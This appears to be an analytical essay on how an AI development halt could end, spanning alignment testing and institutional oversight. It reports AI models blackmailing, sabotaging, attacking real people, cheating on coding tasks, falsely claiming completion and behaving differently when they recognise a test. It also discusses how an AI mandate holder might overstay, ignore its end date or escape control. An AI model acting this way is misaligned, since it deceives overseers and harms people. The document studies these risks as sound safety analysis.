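Using several tests at once helps somewhat, because a developer would find it harder to cheat on all of them than on one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, on the grounds that each has gaps. But a mandate that requires passing every test also gives someone who wants to prolong the halt more chances to stop it from ending.

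*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows how a precise test can go wrong even when nobody is trying to cheat. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of fictional dilemmas in which an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with a larger set of such examples it fell to about 1%.

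An inspector who saw only the last figure might certify a model that still misbehaves, because training on cases that resembled the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

Some training did carry over to unfamiliar situations. Training on conversations in which Claude advises a *user* facing an ethical dilemma gave the same improvement with about 1/28 of the data, and the resulting model also did better on a broader alignment assessment. Another experiment trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the training material looked nothing like the test.

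A model can score well whether or not its training generalizes, and inspectors can't tell which from the score alone. They would need audit questions that the developer had never seen. But a government that fails a secret audit can't check whether the questions were fair, and once inspectors publish the questions, developers can train on them.

### Models that recognize the test

Secret questions don't help much if the model can tell that it is taking a test. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. That figure does not measure how often the thought changed what the model did.

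Evidence on the second point is patchier. Using interpretability tools, Anthropic's reviewers found that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company offered little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried to measure it for the related model Claude Fable 5.2. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which the model took a forbidden shortcut from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

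The OpenAI paper *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed its score substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the score in opposite directions. The line that peralice added also hinted at the purpose of the test, which may be why it worked.

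A certifier can't correct for test awareness by lowering every score by a fixed amount, because even the direction of the error varies. Experts with good access already disagree about its effect. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the evaluation. Washington and Beijing would be unlikely to agree more easily if the end of a halt depended on the answer.

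Tests are better at disqualifying a system than at certifying one, because bad behaviour is still informative when a model suspects a test, while good behaviour deserves less weight. In a July 2026 test, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model thinks nothing is real.

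### From permitted systems to forbidden ones

Even if inspectors solved all these problems and could establish that every AI system allowed under the halt was aligned, they would not have tested the more capable systems that are the reason for the halt, because nobody may build those until it ends.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could succeed in going rogue. His plan for controlling an AI's motivations starts by getting it to follow instructions on safe inputs, where it could not succeed. A halt confines testers to safe inputs almost by design, because a system too weak to seize power never gets a real opportunity to do so. Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only at capability levels where humanity could not recover from a failure. If so, weaker systems would pass the tests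 whether or not stronger ones were safe.

Some evidence suggests that alignment fixes carry over to larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers already knew how to measure these problems, and a model 4.7 times larger may not be fundamentally different from the smaller one.

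Certifying a training method instead of a model is also difficult, because an inspector would have to approve the whole training history, and a more capable model would probably have a new one. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) found that two models could go through identical alignment training and come out with different values, depending on documents they had seen at an earlier stage.

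The best answer to this problem is to relax the halt in small steps, as Finke suggests, and test again after each one. Chen and colleagues' results give some support for small steps. The condition would then need to certify only the next increase in capability, a much weaker claim than "alignment is solved". Some difficulty remains, because at some step an AI first becomes able to succeed at a takeover, and nobody knows in advance which step.

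### How the Federal Reserve tried a date, then a number

The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, faced a much milder version of this drafting problem after the 2008 financial crisis. It had cut its main interest rate almost to zero and wanted people to know how long that would last. In August 2011 its policy committee gave a date, saying that the economy would probably warrant exceptionally low rates at least through mid-2013. It changed the date to late 2014 in January 2012, and to mid-2015 that September. Each time, the public had to guess whether the committee had become more willing to stimulate the economy or just more pessimistic about it.

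In December 2012 the committee switched to numerical thresholds. It would keep rates near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5%, provided it expected inflation one to two years ahead to be no higher than 2.5% and longer-term inflation expectations remained stable. Ben Bernanke, the chairman, stressed that the thresholds were not triggers, meaning that crossing one would allow the committee to raise rates but not oblige it to.

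The committee considered the thresholds consistent with its mid-2015 date, but unemployment fell much faster than that date implied, partly because many people had stopped looking for work and so no longer counted as unemployed. By February 2014 the rate was 6.7%, but the committee did not think the economy was ready for higher interest rates. In March it dropped the 6.5% threshold and said it would instead consider a wide range of information about jobs, inflation and financial conditions. Unemployment fell below 6.5% the next month. The committee first raised rates in December 2015, when unemployment was about 5%.

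The unemployment rate is about as good an indicator as a government could hope for, and it is far better established than any measure of alignment. Statisticians publish it every month by a settled method, and nobody trains the economy to score well on it, as an AI model could be trained to score well on an alignment test. Even so, within 15 months the rate stopped tracking what the committee cared about.

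The Fed's position was easier in other ways too. It could reverse a mistaken rate rise at its next meeting, whereas a mistaken release of superintelligence might be permanent. Its guidance was its own policy, not a bargain with anyone, so it could change the test by a vote. If the holder of an AI mandate dropped a condition that the restrained parties were about to meet, those parties would probably see this as bad faith, even if the holder had excellent reasons.

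### Leaving it to judgement

A sceptic could conclude from the Fed's experience that it is a mistake to write the test in advance. The committee knew more in March 2014 than it had in December 2012, and its judgement was probably better than its formula. The case for judgement is stronger for AI. In the eighth year of a halt, people would know which alignment methods had held up, which new failures had appeared and which research programmes had lost support. It would be odd to ignore this knowledge and apply a benchmark written in the first year.

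This is a good reason not to let any single score end a mandate automatically. But judges would have to rely on the same audits, transcripts and incident records, with the same gaps, and would still be extrapolating to systems that nobody had built. Relying on judgement also gives the restrained parties very little basis for holding the mandate holder to account. A company that has stopped its research can't find out what would get the ban lifted, and a holder who wants to keep the mandate can always say the evidence isn't quite good enough.

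The Fed's thresholds suggest a compromise. A mandate could list tests that AI systems must pass before anyone may consider ending the halt, and leave the final decision to judgement. The tests would serve mainly to rule systems out, which tests do fairly well. This would give some protection against ending the halt too early but none against keeping it too long, because no test result would oblige anyone to end it.

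## What goes wrong when the holder of power judges its own exit?

If tests can only rule AI systems out, somebody still has to decide when the halt should end. The holder of the mandate will usually know more than anyone else about violations, near misses and the state of research. But it will lose its powers if it finds the danger has passed.

Three problems can distort the holder's decision about when to give up power. It may gain money, status or freedom to pursue other aims by staying. It may sincerely overestimate the danger, or how much its own work contains it. It also controls the evidence, because its inspectors choose which data centres to visit and its analysts choose what to record. Appointing honest people addresses the first problem but does little about the other two.

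### A well-meaning holder

When an agency has enforced a halt for six years and nothing terrible has happened, its staff will tend to credit their own work, even if they would happily go home tomorrow if they thought it was safe. They may be right, but if the danger had disappeared in the third year, they would have seen much the same thing. To find out, they would have to let somebody train a forbidden model, which it is their job to prevent. Each violation they catch seems to show that the halt is still needed, and a quiet year seems to show that it is working. The staff are also self-selected, because people who think the danger is exaggerated seldom apply for such jobs.

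Outsiders who want to check the agency's view will mostly be reading the agency's own files. Some of the most important files may have to stay secret, because a full account of how someone nearly built a dangerous system would help the next person who tried.

If an AI replaced the agency, honest error could also end the halt too early. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on aligning their successors. The research ends in an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not "scheming", meaning pursuing a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if the agents doing the research are not scheming, the estimate could be compelling and catastrophically wrong. Developers train agents to produce work that human reviewers approve of, so the surviving mistakes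 will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for, or rely on arguments that no human can follow.

Agents that share training data and methods are also likely to be wrong together. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. If each paper has a one in five chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. That chance rises to one in five if every paper is wrong whenever the shared theory is.

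This argument is mostly theoretical, but Bowkis and colleagues cite two results as evidence that current models already make related errors. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished such tasks 29% of the time. Reviewers can still catch many failures like these fairly easily, so the worry is about subtler ones.

### Vermeule's objection

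Under an old legal rule, *nemo iudex in sua causa*, no one should be judge in their own case. A version appears in Justinian's code. The leading English precedent is Bonham's Case of 1610, in which Chief Justice Coke objected to a college of physicians that claimed the power to fine or imprison people for practising without a licence, and apparently kept part of the fines. A mandate holder that judges its own exit seems to break the rule about as clearly as the college did.

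Vermeule's *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012) calls the rule that no one should judge their own case a misleading half-truth. American legislators set their own salaries, judges rule on the limits of their own jurisdiction, and agencies decide cases they brought themselves. Sometimes there is no impartial alternative. Justice Joseph Story pointed out in 1816 that somebody has to make the final decision, and that if federal courts did not do so on questions of jurisdiction, state courts would, and they have interests of their own. In other cases an impartial judge exists, but using one would be too expensive or sacrifice too much expertise, institutional independence or willingness to act. In 1975 the US Supreme Court allowed a state medical board to investigate doctors, have charges brought against them and then decide the charges. That is close to what Coke had condemned, and the Court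 accepted it largely because modern government could not work without such bodies.

Much of this applies to an AI mandate. A neutral judge would be hard to find, because the restrained parties could have enormous sums at stake and rival governments would have their own reasons to want the halt longer or shorter. The holder also has real expertise.

But Vermeule recommends self-judgment only with safeguards. The framers of the US Constitution let each chamber of Congress expel its own members, but required a two-thirds vote. A president who issued a corrupt pardon could still face impeachment. Voters can remove legislators who pay themselves too much. These protections all depend on other people who can outvote, punish or remove the one who decides. If nobody can dismiss the holder of an AI mandate, most of these protections are missing, and the case for letting it judge itself is much weaker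 than the case for letting Congress set its own pay.

Vermeule also describes local tennis tournaments in which the players call their own lines because referees are expensive. Each player has a reason to be fair while the other can retaliate, but the calls become more self-serving as the match goes on and fewer chances to retaliate remain. A holder deciding whether to give up power for good is like a player making the last call, because the other side will have no later chance to retaliate.

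### Advice from a manager who wants to wait

The economics paper *Timing Decisions in Organizations* (Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko, 2016) studies a milder version of the problem. In one example, a chief executive must decide when to close a struggling plant. The local manager knows more about the plant's prospects but would rather close it later, because moving would be a personal burden. The executive cannot pay the manager to be candid, but does know that the manager favours delay and by how much.

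The executive does best to keep the authority to close the plant, wait for the manager's advice until a cutoff, and then close the plant whatever the manager says. Before the cutoff, the manager has no reason to lie and recommends closure at the time the manager prefers. The executive then realizes that the best time has already passed, so the best remaining choice is to close the plant at once.

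The paper's appendix has a simple example of an investment decision that works the same way. If its units are read as years, the best time to act is equally likely to be anywhere between year 1 and year 2, and the better-informed party wants to act an eighth of a year too late. The decision-maker's loss is the square of the error. The best cutoff is then 1⅞ years.

| Rule | Average loss |
|---|---|
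| Follow the advice, with a cutoff at 1⅞ years | 0.013 |
| Hand over the decision entirely | 0.016 |
| Ignore the advice and act at 1½ years | 0.083 |

A fixed date does badly here because it discards good information to avoid a small bias. It becomes the best rule only when the adviser wants to wait at least half a year too long, because the advice then always comes too late to be worth waiting for.

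Grenadier and colleagues also consider an executive who might learn the truth from another source. The manager then recommends closure sooner, because holding out is less likely to work. Independent information about AI risk could therefore make the holder more candid as well as provide a check on what it says.

The result is encouraging for a mandate whose holder answers to somebody. The manager's bias need not be selfish, so the model also covers a holder who sincerely overrates the danger by a known amount. It also rules out payments, so it applies to a holder whom nobody can pay. But the cutoff works only if, when it arrives, someone else can dismiss the holder or lift the halt without its consent. Otherwise, the holder picks its own date. In a 2015 draft, Grenadier and colleagues concluded that it is never optimal to delegate decisions such as plant closures in this way.

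Two other assumptions fail. The manager knows the truth from the start, whereas the holder of an AI mandate would be learning as it went and might be wrong by an unknown amount. And in the example, acting a month early is as bad as acting a month late, but lifting a halt early could be far worse than lifting it late. A sensible cutoff would therefore have to be later, which would give the holder more opportunity to overstay.

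### Progress that only the holder can see

The manager in Grenadier and colleagues' model has information but no work to do. A mandate holder might also have work, such as funding alignment research or building successor institutions, and could report progress that nobody else can confirm. *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) models a sponsor who pays a researcher to complete a two-stage project. Only the researcher sees the first breakthrough, while everyone sees the second. The researcher can also secretly divert the money.

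A single final deadline works poorly for a project that needs two breakthroughs. A researcher who still lacks the first as the deadline approaches has almost no chance of making both, and so stops working and spends the money. It does not help either if the sponsor threatens to cancel the project for lack of progress at an interim deadline, because the researcher can falsely claim progress.

The best contract has a soft deadline. The sponsor guarantees funding until that date, then asks for a progress report if the project is still unfinished. A researcher who reports the first breakthrough gets a short, firm deadline for the second. A researcher who reports no progress goes on probation, and the sponsor may then cancel the project at random, at a constant rate, until the researcher reports a breakthrough.

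Random cancellation gives researchers a reason to report honestly. Suppose a researcher who reports progress gets two more years. The sponsor then sets the cancellation rate so that, without a breakthrough, probation would also last two years on average. A researcher without progress therefore gains nothing by lying, and one with progress prefers two certain years to a probation that could be cancelled at any time.

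Almost every part of this contract depends on something an AI mandate lacks. If the contract were applied to a mandate, a holder that said alignment was nearly solved would get a short final term, and one that said it was not would go on probation.

The first problem is that the contract relies on a reward for finishing, which an unpaid holder doesn't get. In the simpler one-stage version of the model, this reward must at least equal what the researcher expects to get by carrying on, plus φ/λ, where φ is the benefit per year of diverting the money and λ is the yearly rate of breakthroughs when the researcher works. If a breakthrough takes ten years of honest work on average, φ/λ alone equals ten years of that benefit. An unpaid holder would get nothing for finishing and would lose its job by doing so. It might still finish out of duty, but the contract would give it no reason to.

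The sponsor can also tell when the whole project has succeeded, whereas there is no agreed way to tell when alignment is solved. If the sponsor cancels, only the project is lost, but lifting an AI halt at random would be reckless. It would be more sensible to end the *holder's* tenure at random and keep the halt in place under someone else, but that requires the power to dismiss the holder.

Even a sponsor with that power may not use it. In a related model with late setbacks, Feng, Westerfield and colleagues found that a sponsor who cannot commit to random cancellation gives the contractor more time instead. The holder might have even more freedom if it designed the reporting system itself. Senkov (2022) studies that situation in *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade*.

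### Can an AI certify that alignment is solved?

A further difficulty arises if the holder is an AI and it announces that alignment is solved. As in Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection to the Nanny, people can trust the announcement only if much of alignment was solved before the AI made it. Otherwise, people learn nothing from the AI's announcement, whether it says that alignment is solved or that it isn't, because a misaligned AI might have reasons to say either.

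The first half of this dilemma is not very damaging, because an AI that can judge alignment research well doesn't have to be superintelligent, and aligning it may be much easier. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, does not think researchers are ready to align systems smarter than people. He hopes they can first build a model that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they trust more than themselves to do it. Much of alignment would then already be solved, but the mandate would still have a purpose.

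But people would need to know that they had such a model. Good intentions would not be enough if Bowkis and colleagues are right about honest mistakes. Someone would have to certify the model, using tests with the same weaknesses as the tests for any other AI. People would then face the hard decision at the start of the mandate, when they know least, instead of at the end.

The second half of the dilemma is too strong. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of research and evaluating the process that produced it. If an untrusted AI gives only a verdict, people can evaluate only the process behind it. If it instead provides a method for making a supposedly safe system misbehave, anyone with access to that system can test the method. An untrusted AI can therefore help show that alignment is unsolved, but it is much less help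 in showing that alignment is solved, because an AI that reports no flaws may have missed them or withheld them.

People can also learn something from which way the AI decides, but only if they know which outcome it prefers. When a power-loving official recommends giving up power, the advice is credible because it goes against the official's interest, as with the plant manager. But one misaligned AI might want to keep control of the world's computers, while another might want the halt lifted so that developers could build a successor that shared its goals.

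A more practical reply is to give the AI only a narrow job. A system might be very reliable at finding illegal training runs but bad at deciding whether they should remain illegal. Bowkis and colleagues separate "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from "fuzzy" ones, on which experts may reasonably disagree. Detection is fairly crisp, because inspectors could secretly stage some forbidden runs and count how many the system caught.

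Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that AI can do well under such conditions. Their automated researchers' best methods for fixing alignment failures outperformed ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, each of whom had up to eight hours to develop one. But the study judged the fixes by benchmarks chosen in advance, and nobody has a benchmark for judging whether alignment as a whole is solved.

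The narrow-system reply succeeds for enforcement because it takes the exit decision away from the AI. People would have to make that decision, with the ordinary faults of human holders of power, and they would still depend partly on the system's records. A detector that raised too many false alarms would make the world look more dangerous than it was.

Goertzel's AI Nanny could not use this reply, because its job is to look after the whole world. According to the Alignment Forum entry on the proposal, the Nanny would be open to the possibility that it had misinterpreted its initial goals. This is sensible, but the Nanny itself would decide whether it had misinterpreted them.

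### A date that the holder cannot move

A fixed date avoids these problems only if the holder cannot extend it. Otherwise the holder decides on the last day whether leaving is safe, with the same interests, beliefs and records it would have under a condition-based mandate.

A clause that forbids extension may not be enough to end the mandate. The holder could let the mandate lapse and declare a new emergency the next day. It could ask a legislature for more time and supply most of the evidence for the request. If it controls the monitoring systems and can shut down data centres, it could also ignore the date.

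If an AI holds the power, its builders could write the end date into its goals, as Goertzel proposed with the 200-year limit on his AI Nanny. The AI would then not have to judge whether the danger was over, but when the date arrived, people would still be relying on it to have the goals its builders intended.

People could instead keep some outside means of stopping the AI, such as credentials or a power supply that it cannot renew itself. They could then enforce the date, but they could also dismiss the AI earlier. A binding date therefore needs much the same outside power as the cutoff in Grenadier and colleagues' model. The date would also remove an AI that was right to want more time.

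## Can an independent body decide whether the emergency is over?

If nobody trusts the holder of an emergency mandate to decide when it should end, an outside body could decide instead. Governments have used courts, legislatures, specialist reviewers of security law, and scientific committees to review emergency powers. Those reviews dealt with terrorism, trade and disease, so they are only a rough guide to an AI mandate. Courts and security-law reviewers have generally been more willing to find that a particular measure goes too far than that an emergency has ended.

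| Reviewer | Power over the emergency | What it sees | If it disagrees with the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Can rule against a measure, but seldom decides whether the emergency exists | What the parties file, sometimes including secret evidence | The holder usually complies, then may find another legal basis |
| Legislature | Can end or refuse to renew the power, if the rules give it a vote | Mostly what the executive supplies | Depends on the default rule and the majority required |
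| Security-law reviewer | Recommends changes | Secret files, by custom or legal right | The government can ignore the advice |
| Scientific committee | Advises | Mostly data that governments report | The official it advises decides |

### The Belmarsh case

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the British government declared a public emergency. This let it set aside part of the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows this when an emergency threatens "the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. Under a new law, the government could detain foreign nationals without trial if it suspected them of international terrorism but could not deport them, typically because they might face torture at home. It detained 16 people, some of them in London's Belmarsh prison.

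The detention power had both fixed-date and condition-based endings. It would lapse after 15 months, and every year after that, unless Parliament renewed it. The government also undertook to repeal the power if it judged that the emergency no longer existed.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled on the scheme in December 2004, in *A v Secretary of State for the Home Department*. The judges voted eight to one to let stand a specialist tribunal's finding that an emergency existed, according to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009). The tribunal had seen both public and secret evidence. Lord Hope accepted that no attack was known to be imminent, but said attacks would probably come without warning, so there might never be a time when anyone could call them imminent. Lord Hoffmann, the dissenter, thought terrorism could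 kill many people without threatening the life of the nation.

The judges were much less deferential about the detentions. All but one of them rejected the government's argument that only ministers and Parliament should judge what response was necessary, and the majority found the scheme disproportionate. It did not apply to British suspects, although the threat came from them too. It also let a foreign suspect leave for any country that would accept him. One went to France, which the government would have had little reason to allow if it believed he was planning mass murder.

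The ruling freed nobody at first, because the court's declaration did not bind the government. Most of the remaining detainees stayed locked up until March 2005, when Parliament replaced detention with "control orders" that restricted both British and foreign suspects. The detainees took their case to the European Court of Human Rights, which reached the same two conclusions in 2009. It gave national authorities wide discretion to decide whether an emergency existed, even though Britain was the only country to have suspended Convention rights in response to al-Qaeda. It also declined to require that an emergency be temporary, since the one in Northern Ireland had lasted for many years.

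Judges would probably treat the holder of an AI mandate in much the same way. They would be reluctant to find that the danger had passed if the holder's experts disagreed, especially if disaster might come without warning. They might well object to a halt that banned a company from training a model at home but let it train the same model abroad. But that would not necessarily end the mandate any sooner, because the holder could fix the inconsistency by widening the ban.

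The Strasbourg court also explained why a reviewer needs both information and power. In *Chahal*, an earlier British deportation case, the High Court could order Chahal's release but had not seen all the secret material against him. An advisory panel chaired by a senior judge had seen everything but could only give confidential advice, which the minister was free to reject. The Strasbourg court held that the High Court and the panel together did not give Chahal a proper judicial review of his detention.

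### What the US Supreme Court did not review

In February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the US Supreme Court struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed after declaring emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. The Court held only that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs. It did not decide whether drugs or trade deficits amounted to an emergency, so its ruling did not end the emergencies. The trade court later upheld another measure under the same Act, which ended duty-free entry for low-value goods, according to Law360's *Trade Court Fine With Trump Ending De Minimis Tariff Break*.

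Chief Justice Roberts discussed the declarations in a passage that only two other justices joined. He noted the government's position that no court could review them, and observed that Congress could then restrain the President only with a veto-proof majority. Dozens of emergencies under the Act are still in effect, including the first, which dates from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago.

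Trump responded with a new 10% tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which has both a condition and a date: it applies when the country has "large and serious" balance-of-payments deficits, and the tariff ends after 150 days unless Congress extends it. The government relied on trade deficits to use the section. The Congressional Research Service points out in *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) that the government had earlier told an appeals court that the section had no "obvious application" to trade deficits.

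In May the U.S. Court of International Trade ruled two to one against the new tariff in *The State of Oregon v. United States* (2026). According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the majority accepted that judges may not review factual findings that Congress has left to the President, but said judges may ask whether those findings meet the condition Congress wrote. Thompson Coburn, another law firm, reports that the dissenting judge thought even this review should be "limited and deferential".

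The victory had little immediate effect. The court gave relief to only three of the plaintiffs, and its ruling came almost halfway through the 150 days. In June an appeals court found the government "likely to succeed on the merits" and let it keep collecting the tariff, according to ABC News' *Appeals court says U.S. government can keep collecting 10% tariffs for now* (2026). The tariff was due to expire on July 24 anyway.

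The dispute shows how a court could help with a condition-based mandate. Judges are badly placed to measure AI risk, but they can compare a holder's stated reasons with the words of the mandate. This works best when the words have a settled meaning, though even a settled meaning may become outdated. The trade court's majority interpreted "balance-of-payments deficits" by the measures economists used in 1974. Similarly, a court asked in the tenth year of a halt whether "alignment" had been solved might rely on what researchers meant by the word in the first year.

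A fixed date needs independent review too. The Cato Institute's *State of Oregon v. Trump*, an advocacy brief against the tariffs, argues that a president whose findings nobody can question could escape the 150-day limit by declaring a new crisis when it expires.

### Rising majorities

A legislature can decide that the emergency is over, which judges avoid doing. Whether its vote matters depends largely on the default rule. In 2019 both houses of the US Congress voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the emergency continued because the House fell short of the two-thirds majority needed in each house to override him.

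Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed almost the reverse in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). After a major terrorist attack, the president could act alone for a week or two. An ordinary majority of the legislature could then continue the emergency for about two months. The next two months would require 60% support, the two after that 70%, and every later renewal 80%. Ackerman expected majorities to panic after an attack and wanted a progressively smaller minority to be able to restore normal law. He would also have given opposition parties a majority of seats on the committees overseeing the emergency and immediate access to the government's documents.

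South Africa's constitution gives courts a limited role in deciding whether an emergency continues. Under section 37, a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of the Assembly's members, and each later one needs 60%. Any competent court may also rule on whether the declaration and its extensions are valid, so judges have explicit authority to review whether an emergency exists, which they usually avoid doing.

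The Assembly has 400 seats. If Ackerman's percentages applied to all its members, the numbers would be:

| Renewal | Votes needed to continue | Members who can end the power by not voting for it |
|---|---|---|
| First (both schemes) | 201 | 200 |
| Second (both schemes) | 240 | 161 |
| Third under Ackerman's scheme | 280 | 121 |
| Fourth and later under Ackerman's scheme | 320 | 81 |

South Africa's rule keeps the threshold at 240 votes from the second renewal onwards. Under Ackerman's rule, 81 members could end the power from about the seventh month. The American rule of 2019, applied to a single chamber of this size, would require 267 votes to end it.

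These schemes guard well against overstay, but they would be risky for an AI halt. Ackerman's assumes that the danger fades with time, whereas the danger from AI might grow during a halt as researchers find better algorithms. The restrained companies would have to persuade only one member more than a fifth of the legislature, and they would have a great deal of money to spend on it. Even the South African rule would require about 20 votes over five years. If each had a 95% chance of passing, independently of the others, the halt would have only about a 36% chance of surviving them all. Real votes are not independent, so its chances might be better. Still, a designer who wants a long halt would need longer intervals between votes or a required majority that stops rising.

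A government may also avoid a strict procedure by using a looser one. When COVID-19 reached South Africa in 2020, the government declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute instead of using section 37. The statute let a minister extend the state of disaster a month at a time without a vote in the Assembly, and the government kept it in place for about two years.

### Reviewers who can only recommend

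Britain also has an Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, usually a senior barrister, who reads secret files, talks to the police and intelligence agencies, and publishes reports. The Reviewer has no legal power to demand documents or change the law. Ministers generally cooperate, partly because a Reviewer who complained of obstruction would embarrass them.

Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor has stronger legal powers, including the power to summon witnesses and require documents, but it cannot repeal laws either. In 2012 the first Monitor, Bret Walker, recommended abolishing a preventive detention power that the federal police had never used. In 2014 the government introduced a bill to abolish his office, but it eventually dropped the plan. Later in 2014, Parliament extended the detention power until 2018.

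A third design gave a reviewer some control over whether provisions would lapse by default. The British law behind the Belmarsh detentions set up a committee of senior politicians and other public figures, under Lord Newton, to review it. Any provision that the committee named would lapse after six months unless both houses of Parliament debated the committee's report. In December 2003 the committee named the entire Act and urged the government to replace the detention power quickly. Parliament held the debates, which was all the law required, and the power remained in force until the courts ruled against it a year later.

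The power to require a debate on its report would be useful to an AI reviewer, because the mandate holder could not simply ignore the report. But a duty to debate is easy to satisfy. A duty to hold a recorded vote on the reviewer's recommendation, with written reasons for rejecting it, would make the recommendation harder for the holder to dismiss.

### How the COVID-19 emergency ended

Under the International Health Regulations, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) convenes an emergency committee of outside experts, chosen from a roster, and asks whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". The committee advises, but the Director-General decides whether to declare the emergency and when to end it.

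Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared the COVID-19 emergency on January 30, 2020, a week after the committee split on whether to recommend it. The committee then met about every three months. In January 2023 it said the pandemic was probably at a transition point but advised keeping the emergency in place. At its fifteenth meeting, on May 4, it advised ending the emergency. Deaths, hospital admissions and intensive-care cases were falling, and most people had some immunity. Tedros accepted the advice the next day.

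The emergency ended without the committee finding that COVID-19 was no longer dangerous. The committee acknowledged that new variants might change the situation, and Tedros noted that the disease had killed somebody every three minutes in the previous week. WHO had just published a plan for managing the disease over the longer term, and Tedros arranged for another committee to draft standing recommendations. An AI mandate that ended on the same basis would end because successor arrangements were ready, even if the original problem had not been solved.

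The Director-General can also overrule the experts. In July 2022, nine members of a separate committee opposed declaring an emergency over mpox and six supported it. Tedros declared one anyway and published the split and his reasons, so outsiders could judge the disagreement.

This procedure is orderly, but WHO had an easier job than an AI reviewer would. WHO never had the power to impose lockdowns, so it gave up little by ending the emergency, and Tedros could have declared another one if a worse variant had appeared. Death counts also gave WHO much better evidence about the pandemic than anyone has about whether a more capable AI would be safe.

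### Evidence from many countries

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75% more likely to decline during a state of emergency than outside one. The increase is relative, so a 4% chance of democratic decline would become a 7% chance.

The figure does not show that emergencies cause the decline, because the wars and unrest that lead to an emergency can damage a democracy by themselves, and a leader who already plans to weaken democracy has a good reason to declare an emergency. Lührmann and Rooney's result also averages over emergencies with strong and weak review, so it provides little evidence about which reviewer works best.

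About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt built an index of how much power these provisions give the executive. In *More Power to Government = More People Killed?* (2018), they used the index to compare countries and found that, controlling for severity, natural disasters killed more people where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power. They had not expected this, and thought the most likely explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power.

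That explanation is plausible but hard to test. Countries with weak public services may also be the ones that write sweeping emergency powers, and an index of constitutional texts doesn't measure whether courts and legislatures use their checks. Neither study measures whether emergencies end at the right time. The studies give some reason to worry about a powerful holder, but no basis for choosing between judges, legislators and experts.

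### What an AI reviewer would need

An independent reviewer of an AI mandate would need direct access to the models, training records and incident logs of both the holder and the restrained companies. Much of this would have to stay secret. British terrorism cases used "special advocates", lawyers who see the hidden evidence on a detainee's behalf but may not discuss it with him afterwards. Nine of the 13 serving advocates told a parliamentary committee that this restriction made it very hard to represent anyone. A Canadian procedure let the lawyer stay in contact with the client throughout. That would suit an AI mandate better, because a company's engineers might be the only people who could spot a flaw in a technical case against it.

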